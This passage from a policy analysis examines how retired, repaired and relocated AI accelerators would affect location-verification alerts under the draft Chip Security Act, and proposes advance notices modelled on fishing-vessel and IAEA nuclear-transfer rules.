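OLCF's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) gives an unusually complete account of the disposal of Titan, Summit's predecessor, which Oak Ridge switched off in August 2019. A contractor spent three days draining more than 10,000 pounds of refrigerant. Eight employees of Cray, the manufacturer, then took 23 days to pack 430,000 pounds of equipment, which 15 trucks carried nearly 1,000 miles to a recycler in Dallas.

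Workers there took the cabinets apart by hand and sorted the parts. They sold the memory for reuse and shredded the processors and most of the GPUs to recover precious metals. Cray sent some of the GPUs to another of its supercomputers as spares. If Titan's GPUs had been due to report, they would have sent no reports for about a month before they reached the recycler, and a few might later have appeared at a different site.

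Cray shredded the GPUs because their custom packaging made them hard to resell and the labor to remove them cost too much. Owners of newer chips have more reason to sell. Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* puts used 80 GB A100s at roughly $12,000 to $18,000 each in early 2026. At those prices, the Dublin company's 1,600 chips would be worth $19 million to $29 million.

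### When accelerators retire

#### Accounting life

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. In 2025, that period was six years at Microsoft and Alphabet and 5.5 at Meta, according to Compute Law Blog. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* reports that the company shortened the period from six years to five for some of its servers and networking equipment, starting January 1, 2025. Amazon attributed the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation.

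These estimates can change a lot while the hardware stays in the rack. Amazon used three years until January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). The estimates also don't isolate the accelerator. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) finds the big companies' estimates reasonable but notes that US rules don't require them to split an asset into components. One figure can therefore cover a server's GPUs, case and power supplies.

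Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early, which led to $920 million of accelerated depreciation in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. A company accelerates depreciation when it shortens its estimate of the equipment's useful life, so the charge can come before anyone unplugs a server. The charge doesn't show how many machines Amazon removed, or whether any held accelerators.

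#### Physical service

On February 3, 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said at a Cisco conference that the company had never retired an A100 server, "besides it going back, fail or something like that", as quoted in Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). He said customers still wanted the chips, partly because some scientific calculations need more numerical precision than newer chips offer. A recording of the session, *Cloud & AI at Scale*, is on Cisco's website.

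Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* widens the exception to include servers at the "end of life". That would make the claim almost meaningless, because ordinary retirement is the end of a server's life. The quoted words are narrower and more useful.

AWS first offered A100s in 2020, so its oldest were about five or six years old when Garman spoke. His remark is good evidence that A100s can stay in commercial use for five years, but we can't infer from it how many will reach eight. It is also consistent with Amazon's early retirements, which may have involved other hardware.

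Older accelerators have now completed their service:

| System or chip | End of service | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | August 2019 | About 7 years |
| Summit | November 2024 | About 6 years 5 months |
| Sierra | By October 2025 | About 7 years |
| K80 on Google Cloud and Azure | Before the V100 and P100 | About 7 years from launch |
| V100 on Azure | September 2025 | About 8 years from launch |
| P100 on Google Cloud | September 2026 | About 9 years from launch |

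Summit's age is counted from June 2018, the date in ITPro's *The long goodnight*. Sierra's is counted from its October 2018 launch, which Feldman (2018) reported in *With Sierra, NNSA Embraces Heterogeneous Supercomputing*. The cloud figures come from Zeoli (2026), *How Long Does a GPU Last?* They overstate the time in service of any chip the cloud company bought after launch. They could also understate it, because a company can stop renting out a chip and keep it for its own work.

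Many commentators give GPUs a much shorter life. Compute Law Blog, for example, says they last one to three years under heavy load. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim to a pseudonymous post quoting an anonymous Google employee. Goedecke also cites a study of Titan, in which more than 95% of the better-cooled GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from above 60% to above 90%, depending on a GPU's position in the cabinet.

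Failures alone would remove chips from a modern cluster very slowly. Zeoli breaks down the low replacement rate at Delta, the Illinois supercomputer, into 0.36% a year for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, though these figures are based on only six replaced cards. Owners therefore retire most chips because they have a better use for the money, space or electricity.

Replacement costs give operators a reason to delay retiring old chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data center would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years, but $7 billion if it lasted seven. Old chips can also keep earning money. Zeoli estimates that an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. He reports that CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs until 2029.

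*Hardware Lifecycle-Aware Power Planning in Commercial Hyperscale Datacenters* (Li, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta also keeps older servers, for budgetary and environmental reasons. But an operator that can't get more electricity could have good reason to retire A100s that still work and make a profit. Goedecke cites figures by which a B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the electricity.

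Six years is a reasonable middle assumption, with five and eight as alternatives.

### How many chips retire each year

If a fleet stays the same size and every chip serves six years, one-sixth of the chips, or about 17%, retire each year. A growing fleet retires a smaller share, because the chips reaching the end of their lives come from a time when the owner bought far fewer. If purchases grow by a fraction g each year and each chip lasts L years, the share of the fleet that retires in a year is

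g ÷ ((1 + g)^L − 1).

If purchases grow 50% a year, an operator buys about 11.4 times (1.5^6) as many chips as it did six years earlier. The formula then gives 0.5 ÷ 10.4, or 4.8%.

| Yearly growth in purchases | 5-year life | 6-year life | 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Zeoli uses a similar model and finds that at 50% growth, 61% of cards are two years old or younger, compared with 33% in a fleet that isn't growing. Recent spending has grown faster than that. He puts the four largest buyers' capital spending at about $230 billion in 2024, $380 billion in 2025 and $670 billion in 2026. The totals include buildings and ordinary servers, so they are only a rough guide to the number of chips.

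Chips bought from 2023 to 2026 would retire between 2029 and 2032 if they last six years. A five-year life would bring that forward to 2028–2031, and an eight-year life would delay it to 2031–2034. If chips last six years and purchases track capital spending, nearly three times as many could retire in 2032 as in 2030. If purchases stayed at their 2026 level in later years, the share of installed chips retiring each year would reach 17% by 2032.

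Now take a fleet of 100,000 chips with a seven-day grace period, and suppose that nobody closes the records of retired chips:

| Fleet (six-year life) | Chips retired in a year | Open alerts at the end of the year | Open alerts at any time if records close after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not growing | about 16,700 | about 16,300 | about 1,050 |
| Growing 50% a year | about 4,800 | about 4,700 | about 300 |

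With 500 smuggled chips, only 3% of the year-end alerts would be real in the fleet of constant size, and about 10% in the growing one. The following year would add another batch of false alerts.

The draft Chip Security Act might not produce these alerts for some time. It covers chips that a company exports, reexports or transfers, so it would apparently apply to chips already abroad when the rule starts only if somebody later sold them or moved them to another country. A ten-year-old accelerator could therefore need its first location record when its owner got rid of it. Nvidia's planned reporting rule for foreign GPU clouds could cover installed chips sooner.

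### Reuse by hyperscalers and sales through brokers

Hyperscalers process much of their retired hardware themselves. Microsoft handles decommissioned servers at Circular Centers on its data-center campuses in North America, Europe and Asia (Microsoft, 2025). Staff there test parts and send them for internal reuse, resale or donation to training academies, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). Microsoft reused 3.2 million components through internal and external channels in its 2024 financial year. It reused or recycled 90.9% of its servers and components in 2024, according to its *Circularity in Action* (2025).

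Google takes its old servers apart for reuse or resale. It recovered about 8.8 million components in 2024, including more than 3 million hard drives, according to its *Ten years of data center circularity*. For 2025, Google reports more than 7.5 million, all for internal reuse. Daoud (2026) reports that the company also resold 2.6 million components in 2025 and has resold more than 54 million since 2015.

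None of these totals gives the number of accelerators. A hard drive and an H100 each count as one component, and Microsoft's 90.9% combines reuse, which leaves a working chip somewhere, with recycling, which usually doesn't. The programs do show that the companies have staff and facilities for tracking parts after a server leaves its rack. Reusing a chip on the same campus doesn't change its owner or approximate location. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, describes Meta as never selling its chips.

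Harvesting can still make records inaccurate. When technicians break up an eight-GPU server, its chips may go into eight different servers, perhaps in several countries, and each chip can cause an identity mismatch in its new server, as a repair swap does. A system that records only whole servers would lose track of all eight chips.

Smaller operators usually need an outside company to remove and sell their hardware, and a chip may pass through several owners before anyone switches it on again. Compute Law Blog gives the example of Morgan Stanley, which closed two data centers in 2016 and hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data. The mover sold about 4,900 devices through intermediaries. The bank learned of the problem in 2017, when a consultant in Oklahoma found its data on drives he had bought at auction. Audits of a separate replacement program found 42 servers missing.

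In the Morgan Stanley case, which involved drives and ordinary servers, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found no chain of custody, meaning no continuous record of who held each device. If those devices had been AI chips, the bank could not have told an investigator where they were. Morgan Stanley is a large company, but a university or small cloud provider could have the same weakness.

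Support contracts won't necessarily fill the gap. Nvidia's business support ends when the hardware passes to another company, according to Compute Law Blog, so the new owner may have no account with the manufacturer. US export controls apply to used chips as well as new ones. The blog warns that an operator can be liable if it sells a retired H100 to a buyer who ships it to China. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater.

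The second-hand market may become less orderly when operators retire the chips they bought in 2023–2026. Rajgopal calls this market thin and says its prices swing between shortages and gluts. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a flood of old chips could make prices collapse, as used Tesla prices did when Tesla cut its new-car prices. Owners might then shred chips they had planned to sell, or store them and hope prices recover. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) cites Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that handles retired electronics. Li warns that operators who don't plan for reuse before they install AI hardware can end up with valuable equipment sitting idle. Her company sells such planning, but the concern is reasonable.

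### Proof of destruction or sale

A data-erasure certificate is not enough to close a location record. The US standards agency NIST defines three levels of data removal, which Compute Law Blog summarizes as clearing, purging and destroying. Clearing and purging can leave the hardware working, so only physical destruction of the processor ends the risk of diversion.

| What happened to the chip | Proof | What happens to the record |
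|---|---|---|
| Shredded | A certificate with its serial number and the date, place and method, plus a signed reply shortly beforehand | Closes |
| Sold to a user | The contract, any export license, the buyer's receipt with serial numbers, and a signed reply from the new site | Passes to the buyer |
| Sold to a broker | The broker's receipt with serial numbers and a storage address | Passes to the broker as "stored" |
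| Kept as a spare or for parts | The storeroom's address, or the new server and slot | Stays open with the same owner |
| Erased and switched off | None yet | Stays open with the same owner |

Having a chip sign a fresh random number just before shredding guards against swapped labels, which are also a problem at repair depots. A technician at the recycler could power the chip on, collect the signature and send the chip straight to the shredder in front of a witness. For a broken chip, an inspector would have to compare the markings on the processor itself with the manufacturer's records. Since few GPUs fail, this slower check would apply to a small share of retired chips.

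A regulator should keep the public key of a chip certified as destroyed, even after closing the chip's record. If the chip later answers a ping, the certificate was false. This costs almost nothing but would catch only careless smugglers, since a careful one would never let the chip contact a landmark server.

A seller should stay responsible for chips until the buyer accepts their serial numbers. An investigator can then check a large batch with one file and some arithmetic. In the Dublin example, the recycler's certificate covers 352 chips, the storeroom list covers 96 and the Milan company has accepted 80. If the broker can document only 1,490 of the remaining 1,520, the investigator has to look for 30 serial numbers instead of 1,968.

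## Advance notice and the alerts it could prevent

The Dublin company in the last example knew in week 0 which chips it would switch off in week 4, so it could have told a regulator before any alert opened. A technician in Warsaw gets no warning before a GPU dies, and an operator whose enrollment token has expired may not find out until someone checks the inventory.

| When the operator knows | Operations | What it can file |
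|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months ahead | Site moves, retirement, scheduled maintenance, isolated clusters | A notice before the chips go silent |
| When the work begins | Repairs and chip swaps | A notice on the same day |
| After the chips go silent, if at all | Failed re-enrollment, cable cuts, firewall and proxy faults | An explanation |

An operation can change category partway through. Operators schedule a firmware upgrade weeks ahead, but nobody schedules the host that fails to restart afterwards.

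Large operators already have much of the information that a notice would need. Leonhardi and colleagues describe a "maintenance contract" among the Meta teams involved in maintenance. The company also aligns the work with fault domains, which are groups of servers that one failure could take down together. This planning helped Meta cut the spare capacity it holds for maintenance by about 15% in one quarter of 2025. A company that plans this closely could probably generate notices automatically, but a university would need someone to enter them manually.

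### What a notice has to contain

Google Cloud already sends its TPU customers a machine-readable notice about 90 days before maintenance. It gives the start and end of the window, the number of host machines affected, and whether the work is scheduled or unscheduled. A status field changes from "pending" to "ongoing" and disappears when the work is done. One of the company's examples covers 128 hosts and a four-hour window.

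That format would need three additions for a location check: the identity of each chip, the place it is going, and the evidence that will show it has arrived. A usable notice therefore has these fields:

- Chip identities: serial numbers, plus public keys for chips that have them.
- Operation: for example, a site move, a repair or a retirement.
- Start: the time after which the chips may stop reporting.
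- Expected end: the time by which they will report again or the operator will supply other evidence.
- Destination: the address, and the company that will hold the chips there.
- Closing evidence: what will end the notice.

The Madrid cloud company that moved 1,024 H100s to Zaragoza could have given advance notice listing every serial number, the address of the new hall, a start on day 0 and an expected end on day 16. A signed reply from each chip to a landmark server near Zaragoza would then serve as evidence that the move was complete.

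The evidence needed to close a notice depends on the operation. A repair requires a receipt from the depot for the old chip and a signed reply from the new one. A retirement requires the buyer's acceptance of the serial numbers or a witnessed certificate of destruction. A ping can't close the notice for an isolated cluster, so that notice needs a date for an audit or another substitute check.

Software can then compare each silent chip with the notices on file. A notice matches only if it lists that chip and the silence began after the stated start. If the chip answers from somewhere other than the old site or the stated destination, an alert should go out at once. If it doesn't answer at all, the alert date is the later of two dates:

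- the last report plus the grace period
- the expected end of the notice

With a 14-day grace period, the Madrid chips would have until day 16 to respond. If 1,020 of them responded from Zaragoza by then, four alerts would open.

How much detail a notice needs depends on what the regulator wants to know. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the chip bills, wants exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". If the regulator needs only the country, a notice for the Zaragoza move could leave out the street address.

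### How many alerts each remedy prevents

The number of silent-chip alerts that an operation causes in a year is

yearly alerts = N × r × p × (1 − c).

- N is the number of exported chips in the fleet.
- r is the yearly rate: how many outages the operation causes per chip per year. Only outages of more than a day count here, on the assumption that chips must report daily.
- p is the share of those outages that last longer than the grace period. With no grace period, p is 1.
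- c is the share of the remaining outages that a matching notice covers. With no notice system, c is 0.

If technicians remove 4% of the chips in a 100,000-chip fleet for repair each year, and every removed chip stays silent for more than 14 days, the fleet produces 100,000 × 0.04 = 4,000 alerts a year. If advance notices cover 95% of those chips, 200 alerts remain.

The next table gives the inputs for two fleets. The large one has 100,000 chips and belongs to a hyperscaler whose purchases grow 50% a year. The small one has 1,000 chips, and its owner replaces old chips without expanding.

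| Operation | Outages per 100 chips a year, large fleet | Small fleet | Share over 14 days, large fleet | Small fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late maintenance | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Failed re-enrollment | 1 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Chips removed for repair | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Healthy chips in broken servers | 7 | 14 | 0% | 50% |
| Site moves | 1 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Retirement | 4.8 | 16.7 | 100% | 100% |
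| Isolated clusters | 2 | 0 | 100% | None |
| Network faults | 10 | 10 | 2% | 2% |

Only the input for late upgrades starts from a measured rate. Ding and colleagues found that 2.8% of upgrades at Meta missed their window under the company's newer scheduling method. The table assumes four upgrades a year, the most that Google Cloud allows in the TPU service described above, and assumes that half of the late ones take more than a day. That gives 4 × 2.8% × ½ = 5.6%. The table counts a host still down after 14 days under repair or failed re-enrollment instead.

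The retirement rates follow from an assumed service life of six years. The other inputs are assumptions, mostly carried over from the sections on each operation. Each chip removed from a broken server leaves seven healthy ones behind, or 28 per 100 chips a year. The table assumes that a quarter of those are off for more than a day in the large fleet and half in the small one, which has fewer spares. The rate for network faults is the least well supported, because there is no published figure to base it on.

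Another assumption is that notices cover 95% of events at the hyperscaler, where software files them, and 80% at the small operator, where a person files them. They cover no failed re-enrollments or network faults, because operators don't know about those in advance.

| Operation | Large fleet: no allowance | 14-day grace period | Grace period and notice | Small fleet: no allowance | 14-day grace period | Grace period and notice |
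|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late maintenance | 5,600 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed re-enrollment | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Chips removed for repair | 4,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Healthy chips in broken servers | 7,000 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 70 | 14 |
| Site moves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Retirement | 4,800 | 4,800 | 240 | 167 | 167 | 33 |
| Isolated clusters | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
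| Network faults | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 35,400 | 12,100 | 890 | 563 | 334 | 72 |

The grace period prevents nearly all alerts from maintenance and network faults, because those outages are common but short. Advance notice would not prevent an alert when maintenance runs late, because the notice would cover only the planned two hours and the alert comes when the host is still down a day later.

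Advance notice matters most for retirement, repair, moves and isolated clusters, where a 14-day grace period prevents no alerts. A longer grace period could help with moves, but it would have to exceed the 21 days that the table assumes for each move, and it would give smugglers the same three weeks before an alert. No grace period is long enough for retired or isolated chips.

Neither a notice system nor a grace period works well alone. With only the notice system, the large fleet would still have about 28,000 alerts, assuming repair notices arrived too late to stop an alert after one day. The grace period alone would leave 12,100, and the two together would leave 890. If smugglers had diverted 500 chips from the fleet, as in the earlier illustration, and each caused one alert, real alerts would be 4% of the total with the grace period alone and 36% with both.

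After both remedies, the small fleet still has 72 alerts a year per 1,000 chips, and the large one has about nine. Most of that gap comes from the assumption that the small operator's notices are less complete than the hyperscaler's. If they were equally complete, the small fleet's rate would fall to about 23.

The averages also describe small fleets poorly. An owner with 1,000 chips in one room will move none for many years and then all 1,000 in the same fortnight, under one notice, rather than 50 every year. The table also lists no isolated chips for the small fleet, but a defense laboratory with a fleet of the same size could have 1,000.

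Some of the inputs could be badly wrong. If technicians replaced only 0.45% of chips a year, as at the Illinois supercomputer Delta, the large fleet would have 450 repair alerts rather than 4,000 under the grace period alone. If the large fleet stopped growing, retirement would cause about 16,700 alerts a year without notice and 835 with it. Retirement notices will therefore matter more after 2029, when the chips from the current boom start to leave service.

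#### Deliveries, wrong places and swapped chips

The table leaves out new chips on their way to the data center. A fleet that starts the year with 100,000 chips, retires 4,800 and grows by 50% needs about 54,800 new ones. Nearly all of these would go more than two weeks without reporting. If reports were due from the day of export, deliveries would cause more alerts than all other operations combined, even with a 14-day grace period. Making the first report due at installation avoids these alerts.

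A grace period doesn't prevent wrong-place alerts or identity mismatches, so the formula for them is N × r × (1 − c). In the large fleet, repairs could cause up to 4,000 identity mismatches a year and moves up to 1,000 wrong-place alerts, depending on the checking method. Notices covering 95% of these repairs and moves would leave about 250 of the 5,000 alerts. To prevent a mismatch, a repair notice has to include both the old and new chips' serial numbers, so a technician may have to amend the notice when installing the spare.

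### Two systems that already use notices

#### Fishing-vessel trackers

Many US commercial fishing boats must carry a tracker that regularly sends their position to the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A boat in dry dock has much the same problem as a server awaiting repair. Its owner may need to switch the tracker off, and a silent tracker looks like a boat fishing somewhere it shouldn't. The rules differ by fishery:

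- In the Northeast, an owner may switch the tracker off if the boat will be out of the water for more than 72 consecutive hours. The owner must first obtain a letter of exemption, according to the eCFR. NMFS's *Vessel Monitoring System (VMS) Power Down Exemption Request* adds that boats with certain permits also qualify if they stay at the dock and don't fish for at least 30 days.
- Under a rule that covers boats on the high seas, the owner must send a notice before each power-down. After an exemption in port, a report that the tracker is on again is due at least two hours before the boat leaves, according to the eCFR. A boat can have a long-term exemption if it will be inactive for more than 30 days.
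- For reef fishing in the Gulf, NMFS authorizes the owner once. After that, the owner sends a short message through the tracker before each power-down, at a cost of roughly 13 to 24 cents.
- On the Pacific coast, a 2003 rule from NMFS let owners of groundfish boats send an exemption report when the boat would be out of the water for more than seven days.
- For Atlantic tuna, swordfish and sharks, NOAA's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Vessel Monitoring Systems* names dry-dock repairs as a reason to request an exemption. The owner must have it in writing before switching the tracker off.

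If the notice is wrong, it no longer protects the owner. A boat that leaves the dock with its tracker off breaks the tracking rule, and a false statement on the form is a separate violation. The northeastern regulations also limit many boats to a set number of fishing days. If a tracker stops transmitting without an exemption, the time counts against that limit unless the owner shows that the tracker had an unavoidable fault while the boat was not at sea or not in the fishery.

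A similar presumption would work for chips. For example, an operator with an unexplained silent chip could lose the right to rely on its own notices until it accounted for the chip. This would be much milder than disabling the chip, and it would give the operator a reason to look for it.

Unlike a boat on blocks, which can't fish, a chip that is switched off can still be moved. The letter of exemption is safe because the boat can't commit the violation, and anybody on the quay can see that it is on blocks. A notice that a chip will be silent needs to be backed by evidence when the silent period ends.

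#### Nuclear-material transfers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets out what a country must do before it exports material under safeguards.

The duty applies to shipments above one "effective kilogram", which for plutonium is one kilogram. Smaller shipments to the same country within three months count together. The exporting country must notify the agency after it signs the contract, and normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. The notice includes the material's identity, quantity and composition, the destination country, the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which the recipient takes responsibility.

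The two weeks' notice gives inspectors time to measure the material and seal the container before it leaves. But the agreement doesn't allow the agency to use the notice to delay the shipment.

If the material won't be under IAEA safeguards in the receiving country, the exporter must arrange for that country to confirm the transfer to the agency within three months. The country concerned must also send a special report if anything unusual, including a significant delay, suggests a loss in transit. A late shipment can therefore require an explanation even if it was announced correctly.

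Nuclear shipment notices are a closer model for chips than the fishing exemption, because each notice stays open until somebody else confirms the arrival. But nuclear shipments are far less common than chip repairs, and governments send the notices. Requiring two weeks' advance notice for every swapped GPU would be useless, since the chip has often failed before anybody could write the notice.

The two systems suggest different deadlines for different work:

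| Operation | Deadline for the notice (illustrative) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large site move, bulk retirement or sale | 14 days before shutdown | An inspector can count the chips while they still run |
| Small move or scheduled long outage | Before shutdown | The notice only has to match the silence |
| Repair | Within 3 days of removing the chip | Nobody knows earlier |
| Isolated cluster | Before export | The seller and the regulator can agree on another check |

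### What the draft bill allows

The June 28 draft of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga offered doesn't mention advance notice of moves or repairs and would leave most of the details to the Commerce Department. When the department proposes its rules, it would have to ask the public how companies should submit notifications and share the information securely. Operators could use that consultation to propose a standard notice.

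#### Whether reporting is required

The final rule "may include" a duty to report chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm, so Commerce could lawfully omit that duty. An earlier version, Huizenga's August 2025 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, would have made notification mandatory for license holders.

The trigger for reporting has also changed. The bill as introduced in May 2025 required license holders to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. A chip in a repair depot would not have met that test. In the June 2026 draft, a failure to confirm is enough to require a report. Commerce can choose whether to adopt this newer duty, but if it does, the duty would cover far more lawful chips than the earlier mandatory one would have.

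The text the House and Senate agree on could change this again. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate planned to include the Chip Security Act in its own defense bill, so negotiators had more than the House draft to work from.

#### "Reasonable time"

The reporting duty must take into account "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair the chip security mechanism". The draft gives no number of days. It says the final rule will identify the time, though the sentence could also mean that the rule will identify the mechanism.

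In the clause, "repair" refers to the mechanism, not the chip. An operator with a crashed reporting agent or a blocked firewall port clearly has something to repair. When a chip is on a truck to Zaragoza, its mechanism works but has no power, so there is nothing to repair. If a GPU fails and spends three months at a depot, the operator could argue that the broken chip was part of the mechanism, but the draft leaves this unclear. On a narrow reading, the clause gives time for the failures that a 14-day grace period already covers and none for the longer ones.

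Commerce could avoid the problem in at least two ways. It could set a different reasonable time for each operation and let a valid notice extend it, or it could make notices part of the mechanism. The draft accepts combinations of mechanisms that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip. If the approved combination were pings, notices and proof of arrival, a chip in a documented move would not fail the check until its notice ran out.

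The second approach is stronger legally but requires more from the notice. An operator's unsupported statement that 1,000 chips are on a truck hardly gives significant confidence that they are not in Shenzhen. A carrier's receipt, a recent signed reply from each chip and a short deadline come closer to giving that confidence.

The same sentence of the draft covers evidence of tampering, and there is no good reason to give an operator weeks to report that. But a firmware downgrade can also make a chip fail its integrity check, so a notice of planned firmware work should list the old and new versions.

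#### Attestations that cover repair and disposal

An operator that can use written attestation has less need for notices. It periodically confirms that all its chips are "accounted for", which includes a chip in a depot with a receipt, even if the chip hasn't answered a ping in weeks. The hyperscaler would have one statement and an inventory to support it instead of 4,000 repair alerts. Like the notices, the inventory must record which chip left, when it left, and who has it now.

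The draft requires a company to give a certification first, and qualifies "repair" in it with the words "to the extent such repair is conducted by or under the direct supervision of" the company. This could mean that a company that uses an independent depot can't give the certification. It could also mean that the certification covers only repairs the company does or supervises, and that chips at an independent depot need some other check. The second reading is more practical, and a repair notice with a depot receipt would provide that check.

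"Disposal" can also end a company's control at different points. A company that shreds its old chips on site can keep control until they are destroyed, while one that sells them to a broker gives up control at the sale. The buyer may then need its own mechanism, because selling a chip abroad can count as a transfer or reexport. A retirement notice that stays open until the buyer accepts the serial numbers would show when responsibility passes to the buyer.

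The draft also lets a foreign organization give attestations if the Secretary finds it reliable. But the condition about continuous control mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a Malaysian cloud provider or a French university would have to certify about its repairs.

### What notices would cost

#### Paperwork

The fishing form suggests that a notice can be quick to complete. *PRA Justification*, which supports a revision of the northeastern form, estimates that each request takes five minutes. A chip notice would take longer because somebody has to scan serial numbers and later attach the evidence needed to close the notice.

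Suppose each notice takes 15 minutes to open and 15 to close. The small operator might file about 45 a year, 40 of them for repairs, which would take about 22 hours. Notices for the hyperscaler's 4,000 repairs would take about 2,000 hours, or one full-time employee. Without automation, the work per chip is about the same. But the hyperscaler can eliminate most of those hours by connecting its repair log to the regulator's system, while a university with 1,000 chips probably can't justify writing the software.

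These hours would add to other new duties. Richard Rudometkin of the server supplier International Computer Concepts told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November export rule. He called the process time-consuming but supported the rule if it got products to the right people.

A standard form would help small operators most. Nvidia could add one to Fleet Intelligence, which already holds the serial numbers. Its command for removing a host could include fields for a reason, a destination and an expected date. The server supplier could file repair notices too, since it often knows better than the customer where the old chip went.

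Somebody also has to read the notices. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar argues that even this wouldn't fully close the bureau's resource gap and recommends methods that rely on private companies. Software can match notices to silent chips without an official seeing the notices. Exporters could hold the routine notices and send the bureau only those that expired without evidence. Independent auditors could do the same if BIS set up an accreditation system.

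#### Disclosure of plans

A file of notices would be valuable to a competitor, because a series of retirements shows that a company is making room for new chips, and the destination of a move can reveal an unannounced site. A spy or saboteur would want the dates and routes of trucks carrying $20 million of hardware.

Short notice periods reduce the exposure. Google Cloud's 90 days' notice helps customers who need to reschedule their work, but a location system only needs notice before the chips stop responding, so an hour is enough for a small move.

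An operator could also keep part of the notice sealed. It would disclose the serial numbers, the dates and the country, and file a cryptographic hash of the address and the reason. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Nobody can turn it back into the text, but anybody who later receives the text can check that it produces the same fingerprint. The operator would have to reveal the address only if the chips didn't report again on time, and the hash would expose any change to the address or the reason. The sealed text should include a long random number, because otherwise a competitor could compute hashes for every known data center and look for a match.

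This wouldn't satisfy a classified laboratory, where even the number of chips and the date of a shutdown may be secret. The laboratory would probably have to send its notices through its own government.

#### False notices

A smuggler can also file a notice. Suppose a company in Johor reports that it is moving 500 chips to another hall in Malaysia, but flies them to China instead. If a valid notice cancelled the alert, the diversion would never raise one. If the notice only postpones the alert, the company gains time only until the move is due to end. A 30-day notice would give it 16 more days than a 14-day grace period alone.

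When those days run out, an investigator has a list of 500 serial numbers, a date, an address where the chips should be and the name of the person who said so, which is more than an ordinary silent-chip alert provides. The June 28 draft treats a violation of its rules as a violation of the main export-control law, so a false notice could lead to a case even if nobody recovered the chips.

Postponing alerts also helps honest operators discover losses. During a move of 1,024 chips, a thief might take eight from the loading dock. A system that had deleted the alerts for every chip on the list would never reveal the loss, whereas one that had only postponed them would report eight missing chips on day 16.

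A notice needs a time limit, or a smuggler could keep extending it. Honest operators will sometimes need more time because a building is late or a license hasn't arrived. A reasonable rule would let them extend the notice once, before the deadline, by giving the chips' current address, and would require an inspection or a live video count before a second extension.

Some false notices are much easier to sustain than others. The Johor company can't close its notice for a move, because chips in China can't return a signed reply to a landmark server in Malaysia quickly enough. A false retirement is more dangerous, because a corrupt recycler could certify that it had shredded 500 chips, and those chips would never have to send another reply. Notices for chips in storage, isolated clusters and broken chips at a depot have the same weakness, so inspectors should concentrate on notices that don't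 end with a timed reply.

They wouldn't need to check them all. If a smuggler hides chips behind ten false retirement notices and inspectors check a random 5% of such notices, the chance of examining at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

At 20%, the chance is about 89%. If operators filed 1,000 retirement notices a year and each inspection cost $20,000, as assumed earlier for on-site audits, inspecting 5% of them would cost $1 million a year and inspecting 20% would cost $4 million. The inspector has to arrive before the chips are shredded, which is another reason to ask for 14 days' notice of a bulk retirement.
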